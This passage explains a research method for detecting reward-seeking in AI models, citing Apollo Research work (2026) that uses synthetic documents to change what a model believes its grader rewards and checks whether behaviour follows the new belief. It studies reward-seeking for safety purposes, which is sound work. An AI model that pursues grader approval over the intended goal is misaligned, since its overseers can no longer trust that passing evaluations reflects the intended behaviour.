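A direct test has to separate the grader's approval from the intended goal, as moving the coin separated it from the right-hand wall. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) notes that models pursuing either goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The accompanying article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), presents a method that uses synthetic documents to change what a model believes the grader rewards. Behaviour that follows the new belief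 is evidence of reward-seeking. If the behaviour stays the same, the model may be pursuing the intended goal, or the documents may have changed only what it says about the grader.
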